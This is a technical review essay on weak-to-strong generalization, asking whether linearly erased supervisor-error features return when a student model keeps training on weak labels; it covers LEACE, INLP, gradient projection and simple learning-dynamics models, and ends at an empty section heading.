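# Do erased features come back when a student model keeps training on weak labels?

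## Weak labels, supervisor errors and linear erasure

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model, trained on labels from a less capable one, becomes more accurate than the model that produced the labels. Researchers study it as a stand-in for a problem they expect to face later, when people will have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. The less capable party, whether a model or a person, is called the weak supervisor, and the more capable model is called the student. A weak label is any label from the weak supervisor, right or wrong.

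Student models usually improve on their supervisors by less than they could. One suspected reason is that they learn the supervisor's mistakes along with the task. A proposed remedy is to edit the student's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes an input. If some part of the activations predicts the supervisor's mistakes, an engineer can find and delete it. But the weak labels still contain the mistakes, so further training on those labels still rewards the student for predicting the mistakes. The deleted information may then come back, in the same place or in another form, which is called re-emergence.

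### Two ways to fit a weak label

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the setup its usual form. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on true labels and had it label a fresh set of examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels. Finally they fine-tuned the larger model on true labels instead, to see how well it could have done, and called that result the strong ceiling. Their yardstick is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

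PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 1 means that the student does as well with weak labels as with true ones, and a PGR of 0 means that it does no better than its supervisor. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, they typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks and about a tenth on predicting which chatbot response people prefer. Later work has not closed the gap, which *Trust Functions* (2026) still describes as persistent.

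To see what may go wrong, suppose the task is to judge whether each of 1,000 answers to questions is right. Of these answers, 400 are long and 250 are right, and the share of right answers is the same among long and short ones. The supervisor judges every short answer correctly but approves every long one.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 150, approved | 100, approved |
| Wrong answer | 450, rejected | 300, approved by mistake |

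The supervisor is correct 70 per cent of the time. Its mistakes are systematic, since they all occur on long wrong answers and go in the same direction.

A student can learn to approve an answer when it is right, which is always correct but matches only 70 per cent of these weak labels. It can also learn the supervisor's errors and approve an answer when it is right or long. It then matches every weak label, but is correct only 70 per cent of the time. If the strong ceiling is 100 per cent, the first student has a PGR of 1 and the second a PGR of 0.

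Training favours the second student. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, falls as the student puts more probability on the labels it is given. A student that uses only the correctness of each answer cannot get its average loss on these labels below about 0.5, because correctness does not separate the wrong answers the supervisor approved from the rest of the 750. If the student also uses length, the loss can go to zero. Training therefore rewards the use of any information in the activations that predicts where, and in which direction, the weak labels depart from the truth. This information is the supervisor-error feature. If the supervisor had made its 300 mistakes at random, there would be no such feature, and the student could reproduce the mistakes only by memorising individual examples.

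Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning on weak labels should lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. They hope the student will do better because training is short and a pretrained student already has a good representation of the real task. According to the summary of later theory in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. How often students filter out errors in practice is an empirical question.

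### Finding a feature and deleting it

Researchers find features with probes, small classifiers trained on a network's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. A nonlinear probe adds one or more hidden layers and can detect more complicated patterns. A successful probe of either kind shows that the activations contain the information, but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions, it does not show that the model depends on that information for its decisions.

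Training a probe for supervisor errors requires knowing the truth for at least some examples. Any proposal to delete a supervisor-error feature therefore assumes a small set of trusted labels.

Linear erasure means changing the activations so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen concept from them better than a constant guess. The fitted transformation that does this is called an eraser. The simplest candidate is a projection that removes the direction used by one linear probe. The output of a probe with weights *w* depends only on an activation's component along *w*, so subtracting that component from every activation makes the output the same for every input. This is usually not enough, because a new probe can be trained to predict the concept from a different direction.

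In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) presented iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until new probes fail. They used it to try to remove gender from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A linear classifier told male-biased from female-biased words with 100 per cent accuracy before INLP and 49.3 per cent after 35 rounds.

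Repeating the projection risks losing other information, because every round deletes at least one direction. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) got comparable protection on the same gender task with a single projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They removed the direction that runs from the average activation of one group to the average of the other.

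Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why averages are the right thing to look at. They proved that three statements are equivalent:

- every class of the concept has the same mean activation;
- every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with the concept, meaning that the two show no linear tendency to rise and fall together;
- no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss (a family that includes cross-entropy).

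If all classes have the same mean, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average convex loss than the best constant guess. For a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least the loss it would have if every member of the class sat at the class mean. When the class means coincide, this lower bound is the loss from making the same prediction for every example.

Many transformations equalise the means. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. For an activation *x* with mean μ, the formula is

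r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here W is the whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions which, after whitening, covary with the concept. In words: centre and whiten, pick out the part tied to the concept, convert that part back to the original scale, and subtract it. No iteration is involved. For a concept with two values the formula reduces to

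r(x) = x − c · [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] ÷ [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c]

where *c* is the vector of covariances between the activations and the concept, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations.

Belrose and colleagues use a four-point case in two dimensions, which fits the example of long answers. Let T be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and L be +1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one, with all four combinations equally common. Suppose we want to erase L, and the student's activation is the pair (T, T + L), so the second coordinate mixes truth with length.

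| Answer | Activation | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, long | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| Right, short | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Wrong, long | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Wrong, short | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

Before erasure, the long answers average (0, 1) and the short ones (0, −1). The covariance vector *c* is (0, 1), the two coordinates have variances 1 and 2, and their covariance is 1. With these values, LEACE subtracts x₂ − x₁, which is exactly L, from the second coordinate. This removes length and leaves truth intact, and both groups now average (0, 0).

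INLP does worse here. The best linear classifier for length uses x₂ − x₁, so INLP projects away the diagonal direction (−1, 1). Afterwards the long answers still average (0.5, 0.5) and the short ones (−0.5, −0.5), and a second probe can classify three of the four points correctly. A second round removes the only remaining direction, and with it the information about truth. The best direction for classifying a concept need not be the direction in which the activations shift when the concept changes. An orthogonal projection that sets the second coordinate to zero would also erase length in one step, but its mean squared change would be 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

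The difference is large in real networks. Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds of INLP to remove part-of-speech information (18 categories) from one layer of the language model BERT. This erased 360 dimensions, but probes still did better than chance. LEACE removed the information by erasing 17 dimensions.

### What exactly should the eraser remove?

The example above erased length. In practice, nobody may know that length is causing the supervisor's mistakes. The natural alternative, which is risky, is to target the mistakes themselves by fitting the eraser to separate the examples that the supervisor got wrong from those it got right.

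Suppose the student in the 1,000-answer example has the cleanest activations possible, the pair (T, L). All 300 of the supervisor's mistakes are long wrong answers. After LEACE erases "the supervisor was mistaken", the only usable quantity left is 2.4T + L, which equals 3.4 for right long answers, 1.4 for right short ones, −1.4 for wrong long ones and −3.4 for wrong short ones. The mistaken group and the remaining answers both average −1.4, so the guarantee holds and a linear probe fitted for mistakes in the ordinary way learns nothing. But a student that approves every answer scoring above −2.4 still reproduces all 1,000 weak labels, including the 300 mistakes.

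The cause is an association between the supervisor's mistakes and the truth. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that when a two-valued task and a two-valued concept are associated, no eraser can equalise the concept's means both over the whole dataset and within each task label without also removing the linear signal for the task. Erasing over the whole dataset therefore either reduces task accuracy or leaves the concept readable among examples with the same task label. They tested this on 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, and the leftover information persisted in all four image models they tried. With yes-or-no labels, supervisor errors are always associated with the truth, at least when mistaken approvals are distinguished from mistaken rejections, because only wrong answers can be mistakenly approved and only right ones mistakenly rejected.

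Erasing within each true label separately avoids this problem. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested a version for INLP that trains each round's probe on examples from a single task class, and He and colleagues give a closed-form version of LEACE. Among the wrong answers in the example, the ones the supervisor mislabeled differ from the rest only in length, so this eraser removes length without removing truth. It requires the true label and the error label for the same examples, but anyone who knows where the supervisor went wrong has both.

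### Two limits of the guarantee

Even when linear erasure targets the right feature, it protects only against linear classifiers. Two groups can have the same average but different spreads, which a nonlinear probe can detect. In Ravfogel and colleagues' word-embedding experiment, INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 49.3 per cent, but a network with one hidden layer, trained on the same erased vectors, reached 85.0 per cent. This matters for a deep student because the layers above the erased one are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues left open whether a model would learn during training to get around an erasure by encoding the concept entirely nonlinearly.

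The guarantee also covers only the distribution of activations used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues point out that it holds exactly on the fitting sample but not automatically on new data. The problem is worse for a student that keeps training, because its activations change with every update. In the four-point example, if training shifts the first coordinate from T to T + 0.5L while the LEACE eraser stays fixed, the eraser still copies the first coordinate into the second. Long answers then average 0.5 on both coordinates and short ones −0.5, and a linear probe can classify length correctly for three of the four points.

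### Ways to combine erasure with training

Whether an erased feature comes back therefore depends on whether the erasure stays in place while the student trains. The evidence on weak labels is indirect, because no published experiment appears to have erased a supervisor-error feature and then continued training on the same weak labels.

One-shot erasure on trainable weights constrains the student least. LEACE and INLP each apply a matrix, and LEACE also adds a constant, so an engineer can merge the eraser into the network's neighbouring weights and leave no separate component. When training resumes, nothing enforces the erasure, and updates can reverse the changes to those weights.

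One can instead erase once and freeze the representation. Ravfogel and colleagues did this for fair classification. They trained a network, froze everything below the last layer, inserted the eraser, and retrained only the last layer. Because neither the activations nor the eraser can change, the linear guarantee holds throughout training for the data used to fit the eraser. However, the student can't learn anything new below the last layer, and freezing protects only against a linear learner. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, used LEACE to remove linear information about the class labels from image datasets, then trained full neural networks to predict those labels. The networks still learned, but more slowly and with a higher final loss.

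Fixed erasure leaves the whole student trainable but applies the same eraser on every forward pass. The engineer fits the eraser once, usually on the student before fine-tuning. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) do this in concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from a language model's activations throughout training. The student cannot bring the feature back along an erased direction, but it can still learn to represent it along another, as the drifting coordinate in the example above shows.

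Refitted erasure recomputes the eraser at intervals from the student's current activations, which is meant to correct for drift. The interval has to be tuned. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) recomputed a concept's direction every 100 training steps in an image classifier, and also tested other intervals. Much of their work penalises the model for relying on that direction instead of deleting it, but the direction still has to be updated as the model changes. A refitted eraser can also act at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues showed how to do in a network that is not training.

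Gradient projection leaves the activations alone and restricts the weight updates. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue for it on the ground that a pretrained model may need the unwanted direction for legitimate purposes, so that deleting it does harm. For each weight matrix they identify an input direction *v* and an output direction *u* through which the unwanted feature acts, both of length one. At every step they replace the gradient G with

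G − (uᵀ G v) u vᵀ

which removes the part of the update that would strengthen or weaken that particular connection. With the common optimiser AdamW the match is only approximate, because AdamW rescales gradients before applying them. They measured the leak and found it small: the share of the total weight change lying along the unwanted connection fell by a factor of 49 on average.

Gradient projection is not strictly erasure, because a student that could tell long answers from short ones before fine-tuning can still do so afterwards, and a probe will still detect length in its activations. The projection blocks one way that training on weak labels could teach the student to use this knowledge to imitate the supervisor, but training could still do so through other changes to the weights.

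## Evidence that students learn their supervisor's errors

Whether an erased feature comes back depends partly on how strongly the weak labels reward it. The example of the 1,000 answers was designed so that this reward was large. Real weak labels are messier, and students trained on them do learn their supervisors' errors, but how many they learn depends heavily on the kind of error and on how long they train.

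### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Burns and colleagues tracked their students' accuracy on the true labels during training on the weak ones. In reward modelling, the task of predicting which chatbot response people prefer, a student only slightly stronger than its supervisor typically kept improving until training ended. When the gap between the two models was large, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the student had gone through the data once. Memorising is unlikely to have caused that fall, because the student had not yet seen any example twice. It had probably learned a pattern that carries over from one example to the next and lowers its accuracy on new questions.

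To measure how much the later training hurt, they compared the end of training with the step at which accuracy on the true labels peaked. Finding that step requires the true labels, so nobody could stop there in practice. PGR was about 15 percentage points higher at the peak than at the end on language tasks, and about 5 points higher on reward modelling. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels, which doesn't require true labels, recovered only about 5 of the 15 points. A student that is learning its supervisor's errors still appears to improve when scored against the weak labels, and so would a student in which an erased feature was coming back.

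A second measure is how often student and supervisor agree. A student that got everything right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, across all their tasks and model sizes. For yes-or-no labels, agreement equals the supervisor's accuracy, minus the share of examples on which only the student is wrong, plus the share on which both are wrong. So if agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, the student shares more mistakes with its supervisor than it makes alone. Some of those shared mistakes may be coincidence, because both models can independently get a hard question wrong, but coincidence is unlikely to produce the pattern across all tasks and model sizes.

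However, at the end of training, larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit those errors and did not stop early. This is compatible with accuracy falling most during training when the gap between student and supervisor is large. A large student starts with a good grasp of the task, so it can lose some of that and still finish with fewer copied errors than a small student.

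Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when fine-tuning data are limited. They warn against relying on this difficulty, because future models will probably represent human behaviour well and so may predict human supervisors' mistakes much more easily than GPT-4 predicted those of a small language model.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tests an extra loss term meant to counteract the copying directly. The term rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak label. Unlike an eraser, it changes the training objective. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. It also reduced the copying of errors.

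### Errors that are easy to imitate

The same group then varied the errors while holding the supervisor's accuracy fixed. In the simplest version, they trained only linear classifiers on one model's activations on SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor used the first *k* coordinates of the activations and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. Supervisors trained on 10,000 examples, then labelled another 13,000 for the students.

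With these perfectly imitable errors, students barely improved on their supervisors and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. The researchers then used true labels instead, flipping them at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. Students can't predict random flips, and they became substantially more accurate than their labels. In the mixed case, the researchers took labels from a supervisor that used 300 coordinates and added random flips. Students ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, because they averaged out the noise but kept the systematic errors.

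A further experiment on the full set of language tasks flipped as many labels as a real weak model would get wrong, but each version chose them differently: at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, or on the examples where a well-trained strong model was least or most confident. PGR varied widely between versions, as did how soon students overfitted, if they did. With a real weak model's errors, students often generalised well for a while before they began to overfit. With errors on the longest prompts they overfitted much faster, and with random errors they often kept improving throughout. Length, the feature that the supervisor in the 1,000-answer example relied on, was among the quickest for a student to learn in this experiment.

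Burns and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the student can read the supervisor's answer, by stating the weak label in every prompt and asking for the student's own answer. The average PGR was 0.002 without the confidence term and 0.046 with it, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the unaltered tasks.

### Replications and other tasks

EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. After excluding four datasets on which every model was almost perfect, they found that the student beat its supervisor on all 21 that remained. Their Bayesian explanation is that the weak labels provide more evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but a pretrained student starts with a stronger prior in favour of the truth. On this view, enough weakly labelled data will outweigh that prior, and the student will learn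 the supervisor's rules of thumb.

EleutherAI also tried to make students resist their supervisor's errors for longer. They had a trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself, tried three alternative loss functions, and fitted probes to Llama's activations to find and drop suspicious labels. None of these methods helped consistently. The confidence term beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, which is weak evidence of a real effect (p = 0.135 on a paired t-test). These interventions changed the labels, the data or the loss, and none erased anything from the student.

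EleutherAI favours another explanation for the negative results, which is that ordinary training may already draw out nearly all the ability a model of this size has on these tasks. If so, a supervisor-error feature was doing little harm to the student's performance, and erasing it could not have helped much. A fair test of erasure would need a wider gap between the models, or supervisor errors that are easier to imitate.

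How much a student gains also depends on how far its mistakes already overlap with its supervisor's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the same language tasks, using the confidence term. They measured the overlap before training the student, counting only the part beyond what the two models' accuracies would produce by chance. Students gained less when the overlap was greater (r = −0.85), but much of that correlation came from differences in accuracy between the two models. After controlling for these, the correlation was −0.35, still clearly different from zero.

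They also looked at the test questions that the supervisor got wrong but that the same student, trained on true labels, got right. Copying an error does the most harm on these questions, because the student could have learned the right answer. With models of one to nine billion parameters and a loss designed to discourage copying, the student trained on weak labels answered 71.9 per cent of them correctly and gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28 per cent.

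Weak labels can do more harm in mathematics, where each label is a whole worked answer. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, used Llama 3 8B Instruct to supervise Llama 3 70B on grade-school word problems. Plain training recovered only 7.19 per cent of the performance gap. They then sampled ten answers per question from the supervisor and kept only the questions it answered consistently, which raises the share of correct labels. Training on those questions recovered 98.56 per cent of the gap.

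Filtering raised the student's accuracy from 75.2 to 80.3 per cent, a modest gain in absolute terms because the whole gap was only about 5.6 percentage points. On a harder set of problems, the filtered student did better than the one trained on reference answers, with a PGR of about 113 per cent. Removing errors cannot explain a result above 100 per cent, so filtering must have helped in some other way as well. Even so, the comparison suggests that wrong labels caused much of the shortfall.

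In *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026), students reproduced their assigned labels on more than 97 per cent of queries on average, even though the label sources differed greatly in accuracy. Students did better mainly when their labels were better. Copying on this scale does not require a supervisor-error feature, because a model can also memorise individual answers.

### Why the errors come late

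Theory explains why students tend to learn the truth first and the errors afterwards. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) gives the clearest account. It studies small image-like inputs made of three patches, two that carry signals about the label and one that is noise. An easy signal points in one direction for each label. A hard signal can appear with either a plus or a minus sign, so a linear network cannot use it. The supervisor is a linear network, and about half its labels are wrong on inputs that contain only hard signals. The student is a two-layer network that can handle both signs.

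Their theorem assumes that data are plentiful enough for the signals to outweigh the noise, that easy signals are stronger or more common than hard ones, and that inputs with both kinds of signal are much more common than inputs with only hard ones. It also requires high-dimensional inputs, a small initialisation and small training steps. Under these conditions, at some point early in training, the student predicts the true label of every training example, even where the weak label is wrong, and makes almost no errors on new inputs. It does this by learning the hard signals from inputs with both kinds of signal, which the supervisor labels correctly.

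The theorem covers only that early point. Oh and colleagues did not prove what happens later, but they observed it in simulations. When the student trained on 20,000 examples labelled by a supervisor that was right 85.1 per cent of the time, its accuracy on new inputs became nearly perfect and then declined, while its fit to the weak labels kept improving. In such runs, the student's accuracy often ended no higher than the supervisor's.

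Their explanation is based on how strongly each example affects the weights. With the logistic loss, this effect is proportional to the probability that the student gives to the opposite of the assigned label. If the student gives the truth a probability of 98 per cent on every example, a correctly labelled example has a relative effect of 0.02 and a wrongly labelled one has 0.98. If one label in ten is wrong, the wrong labels together have more than five times the effect of the correct ones (0.098 against 0.018). As the student gives the truth a higher probability, a larger share of the gradient comes from the supervisor's mistakes.

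If someone erases the supervisor-error feature from a student but leaves its knowledge of the truth intact, the student fits the correct labels and contradicts the wrong ones. Most of what it can still learn from further training on the same labels is therefore the errors. This doesn't explain how gradient descent would rebuild the feature.

A student can also fit wrong labels without learning any general rule about them. Oh and colleagues show that when data are scarcer, the student lowers its loss mainly by memorising the noise in each example. With 2,000 examples, it did this and still became more accurate than its supervisor, but with 75 it did not. On altered images of handwritten digits, the student's average advantage was 2.4 percentage points with 1,000 weak labels and 0.7 with 2,500. Accuracy varied between runs by one to three points, so this difference is suggestive at best.

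*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a related danger in a different simple network. The student has a hard but general ability from pretraining and learns an easier, specialised skill from its supervisor. If it trains too long on the supervisor's labels, it can forget the hard ability.

### A limit set by the supervisor's bias

The decline that Oh and colleagues observed is one possible end to training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove something milder: early gains, followed by a limit that more training on the same labels does not remove. In their model the label depends on a single direction in the input, and the student is a vector that tries to match it. After *T* training steps, and ignoring a term that vanishes in high dimensions, the expected squared distance between the student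 and the true direction is at most

q · D₀ + (1 − q) · D∞, where D∞ = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

D₀ bounds the distance at the start, and *q* shrinks from 1 towards 0 during training, so the bound moves from D₀ to D∞. The quantity φ is the maximum amount by which the weak labels can shift the average gradient away from the true one, and μ measures how strongly the true gradient pulls the student towards the truth. The first part of D∞ comes from the step size δ and the gradient noise *G*, and smaller steps reduce it. The second part comes from the supervisor's bias and does not depend on the step size.

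The proof assumes that inputs are Gaussian with one dominant direction, that pretraining has already put the student close to the truth, that φ is small compared with μ, and that every training step uses a fresh example. The result is an upper bound, so it does not prove that the student must be as bad as D∞. It also cannot explain a later decline in performance, because the bound only falls. Yao and colleagues did see such a decline in simulations, where well-initialised students overtook the supervisor and then drifted slowly back towards its level over 2,000 steps.

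They then tested hundreds of intermediate checkpoints of two language models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B. Students taken from early in pretraining could not beat their supervisors, but later ones could, with gains that eventually levelled off. The experiments trained only a linear layer on top of each frozen model, so the results are evidence about how closely a student follows its supervisor, not about how training changes its hidden layers.

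Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, do let hidden layers change. They study a two-layer student that already encodes, for each task, a small subspace containing the right feature. They assume Gaussian data, a symmetric reward function for the target task, and training inputs that nearly all concern that task. Under these assumptions, they prove that the student finds the right feature to within an error that depends partly on how inaccurate the supervisor is. The proof doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

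Adding weak labels can make a student perform worse. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse linear regression in which student and supervisor have the same capacity and both train to convergence without regularisation. The student beats its supervisor only when the number of weak labels falls within one or two intermediate ranges, which depend on the data and the noise. With too few labels it lacks information about the task, and with too many it can reproduce its supervisor in full, including the noise. In a second model, which gives the student more features than its supervisor, extra weak labels are harmful only while the number of labels limits the student more than its width does, and they help when width is the tighter limit. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in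 language models, where adding teacher-labelled examples eventually made students overfit to their teacher.

### Errors that a student can and cannot represent

*Accuracy Is Not Value* shows exactly which supervisor errors a linear student learns. Under squared loss, a student that can represent only some functions of the input has the error it would have had with true labels, plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. The paper gives two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the largest component of the supervisors' error.

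An eraser is meant to make the student unable to represent the supervisor's error. But the theorem doesn't cover nonlinear fine-tuning, which can change what the student is able to represent.

Some errors would survive erasure even in a frozen student. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors trained on unbalanced data, such as photographs in which cows nearly always stand in pastures. In this example, the core features show the animal and the group features show whether the background is typical. The theorems assume that both models use linear regression on fixed Gaussian features that are good enough for the task, in the limit where the number of core features and the amount of data grow together.

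If atypical backgrounds are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the examples it labels for the student, the student beats its supervisor, given enough weak labels. If the proportions differ, the student may not beat its supervisor even with unlimited labels, and the student's error tends to grow with the square of the difference. This holds even when the two models represent backgrounds in completely unrelated ways. The student then cannot copy the supervisor's background feature, but the error still reaches it through the weights on the core features, so deleting all information about backgrounds from the student would not remove the error.

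Tests on four image datasets, again with frozen models and a trainable final layer, broadly matched the theory. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, students gained most if their own data were equally unbalanced, and gained less as their data became more balanced. An engineer who erases the background, assuming it is the feature behind the supervisor's errors, may therefore remove only part of what the student learns from the supervisor.

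### The missing experiment

None of this work involves erasure. A search of research preprints in early December 2026 found no study in which researchers erased a supervisor-error feature and then continued training on the same weak labels. The search did not cover blogs and forums, which could contain an informal test. The rest of the evidence therefore comes from other fields, where researchers erased a concept and then trained on data that rewarded it.

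The pressure should be strongest when the supervisor's errors follow a simple rule, weak labels are plentiful, and training continues long after the student has learned the task. It should be weak when errors are nearly random or hard for the student to predict, or when training is short. Most experiments with small language models as supervisors fall between these extremes. Human supervision may create stronger pressure if future models can predict human mistakes as well as Burns and colleagues fear.

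A feature that a linear probe can find from a small set of trusted labels is also easy for a student to learn from many weak ones. The errors that are easiest to erase are therefore likely to be the ones most prone to return when the student keeps training on weak labels.

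## How gradient descent can rebuild an erased feature

Weak labels reward a student for learning its supervisor's errors, but that doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will relearn an erased feature, or show how long relearning would take. We can work out both in a model small enough to solve by hand. The model is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience, but its equations also appear in published analyses of larger networks.

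Let the weak label be

y = t + c·e

where *t* is the truth and *e* is the part of the label that is uncorrelated with the truth. Both have mean zero and variance 1, so *c* measures how strongly the error affects the label. The student predicts a·t + b·e, and training minimises half the average squared difference between prediction and label. Because *t* and *e* are uncorrelated, the loss splits into two parts:

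loss = ½(1 − a)² + ½(c − b)²

The loss is zero when a = 1 and b = c. A student that follows only the truth has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives a loss of c²/2. So b measures how much of the supervisor's error the student has learned.

Suppose the labels are yes or no, right and wrong answers are equally common, and the supervisor mislabels a share *p* of each. If we rescale the labels so that the truth has a coefficient of 1, then c = 2√(p(1 − p)) ÷ (1 − 2p). This is about 0.48 for a supervisor that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, 0.75 at 10 per cent and 2.3 at 30 per cent. The examples below use c = 0.5.

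### Frozen representations

Suppose first that the student's activations contain *t* and *e* as separate coordinates, and that only the last layer, the readout, is trained. Someone sets the readout's weight on *e* to zero and resumes training. Gradient descent then closes the gap at a rate proportional to its size:

db/ds = c − b, so b = c(1 − exp(−s))

Here *s* is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, half the weight returns by step 69 (*s* = 0.69) and 95 per cent by step 300 (*s* = 3). The edit stopped the student from using *e* but left *e* in the activations, where the readout could learn to use it again.

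Now suppose we project *e* out of the activations and freeze every layer that produces them. The prediction then has zero covariance with *e* whatever the readout weights are, so *b* stays at zero however long training lasts, and a loss of c²/2, or 0.125, remains.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compares training every layer with training only a readout on frozen features, in linear networks whose pretrained features are already good. Training every layer changes those features. It gives better results when the test data resemble the training data, but worse results when they differ greatly. Weak labels contain the supervisor's errors, so fitting them better isn't always an advantage.

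### Two trainable layers

If the representation also trains, *e* reaches the prediction in two stages. A lower layer writes it into the activations with weight *u*, and the readout picks it up with weight *v*, so b = uv. Gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

du/ds = v(c − b) and dv/ds = u(c − b)

Each weight grows in proportion to the other. If they are equal, or balanced, then u² = v² = b, and the product rule gives

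db/ds = (u² + v²)(c − b) = 2b(c − b)

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived and solved this equation for linear networks with one hidden layer. Starting from a small value b₀, the time until *b* reaches half of *c* is

s = ln((c − b₀) ÷ b₀) ÷ 2c

| *b* left after erasure | Half recovered at | Steps at a learning rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
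| 0.01 | s = 3.9 | 389 |
| 0.0001 | s = 8.5 | 852 |
| 0.000001 | s = 13.1 | 1,312 |
| 0.00000001 | s = 17.7 | 1,773 |

Making the erasure a hundred times more thorough delays the feature's return by only about 4.6 units of *s*. *b* stays small for most of the delay. Starting from 0.0001, it is only 3 per cent of *c* at *s* = 5 but reaches 97 per cent by *s* = 12. A follow-up test that stopped at *s* = 5 would wrongly suggest that the erasure had held.

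If both weights are exactly zero, their gradients are also zero and *b* stays at zero. Saxe and colleagues point out that this resting point is unstable. It is a saddle, so weights of equal size and opposite sign shrink back towards it, but almost any other small disturbance grows. An eraser fitted to a finite sample is never exact, so a real student is unlikely to stay at the saddle.

The delay in the table also requires the eraser to suppress both weights, which one-shot erasure often does not do. An engineer who merges the eraser into the layer below sets *u* to zero and leaves *v* alone, while merging it into the layer above does the reverse. With u = 0 and v = 1, *u* starts growing at rate *c* immediately. Saxe and colleagues showed that v² − u² stays constant during training, so the equation becomes

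db/ds = (c − b)√(1 + 4b²)

Half the error then returns in about 0.66 units, compared with 8.5 for balanced weights starting at b = 0.0001, so the logarithmic delay is closer to a best case for the eraser than to a typical case.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, find the same distinction in deep networks with smooth nonlinearities. They start the first *r* layers with small weights of size ε and calculate how long the network takes to begin learning. With one small layer, the time doesn't depend on ε. With two, it grows as log(1/ε) as ε shrinks, and with three or more it grows much faster, as 1/ε^(r−2). If each weight in a three-layer version of the small model starts at 0.01, *b* again starts at 0.000001, but half-recovery takes about 198 units instead of 13.1.

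In principle, suppressing a feature in several consecutive layers could delay its return for a long time. But Rawal and DeWeese study a whole network that starts with almost no output. In a trained student, the neighbouring layers already represent the truth at full strength, and a feature can often use the same weights. The case with one small layer is probably the closest match to a trained student.

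Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, does little to keep the error from returning at ordinary strengths. A decay of strength λ changes the balanced equation to db/ds = 2b(c − λ − b), so the error still returns unless λ is at least as large as c. Decay that strong would also remove any useful feature whose effect on the labels is no larger than the error's.

### How many weak labels does it take?

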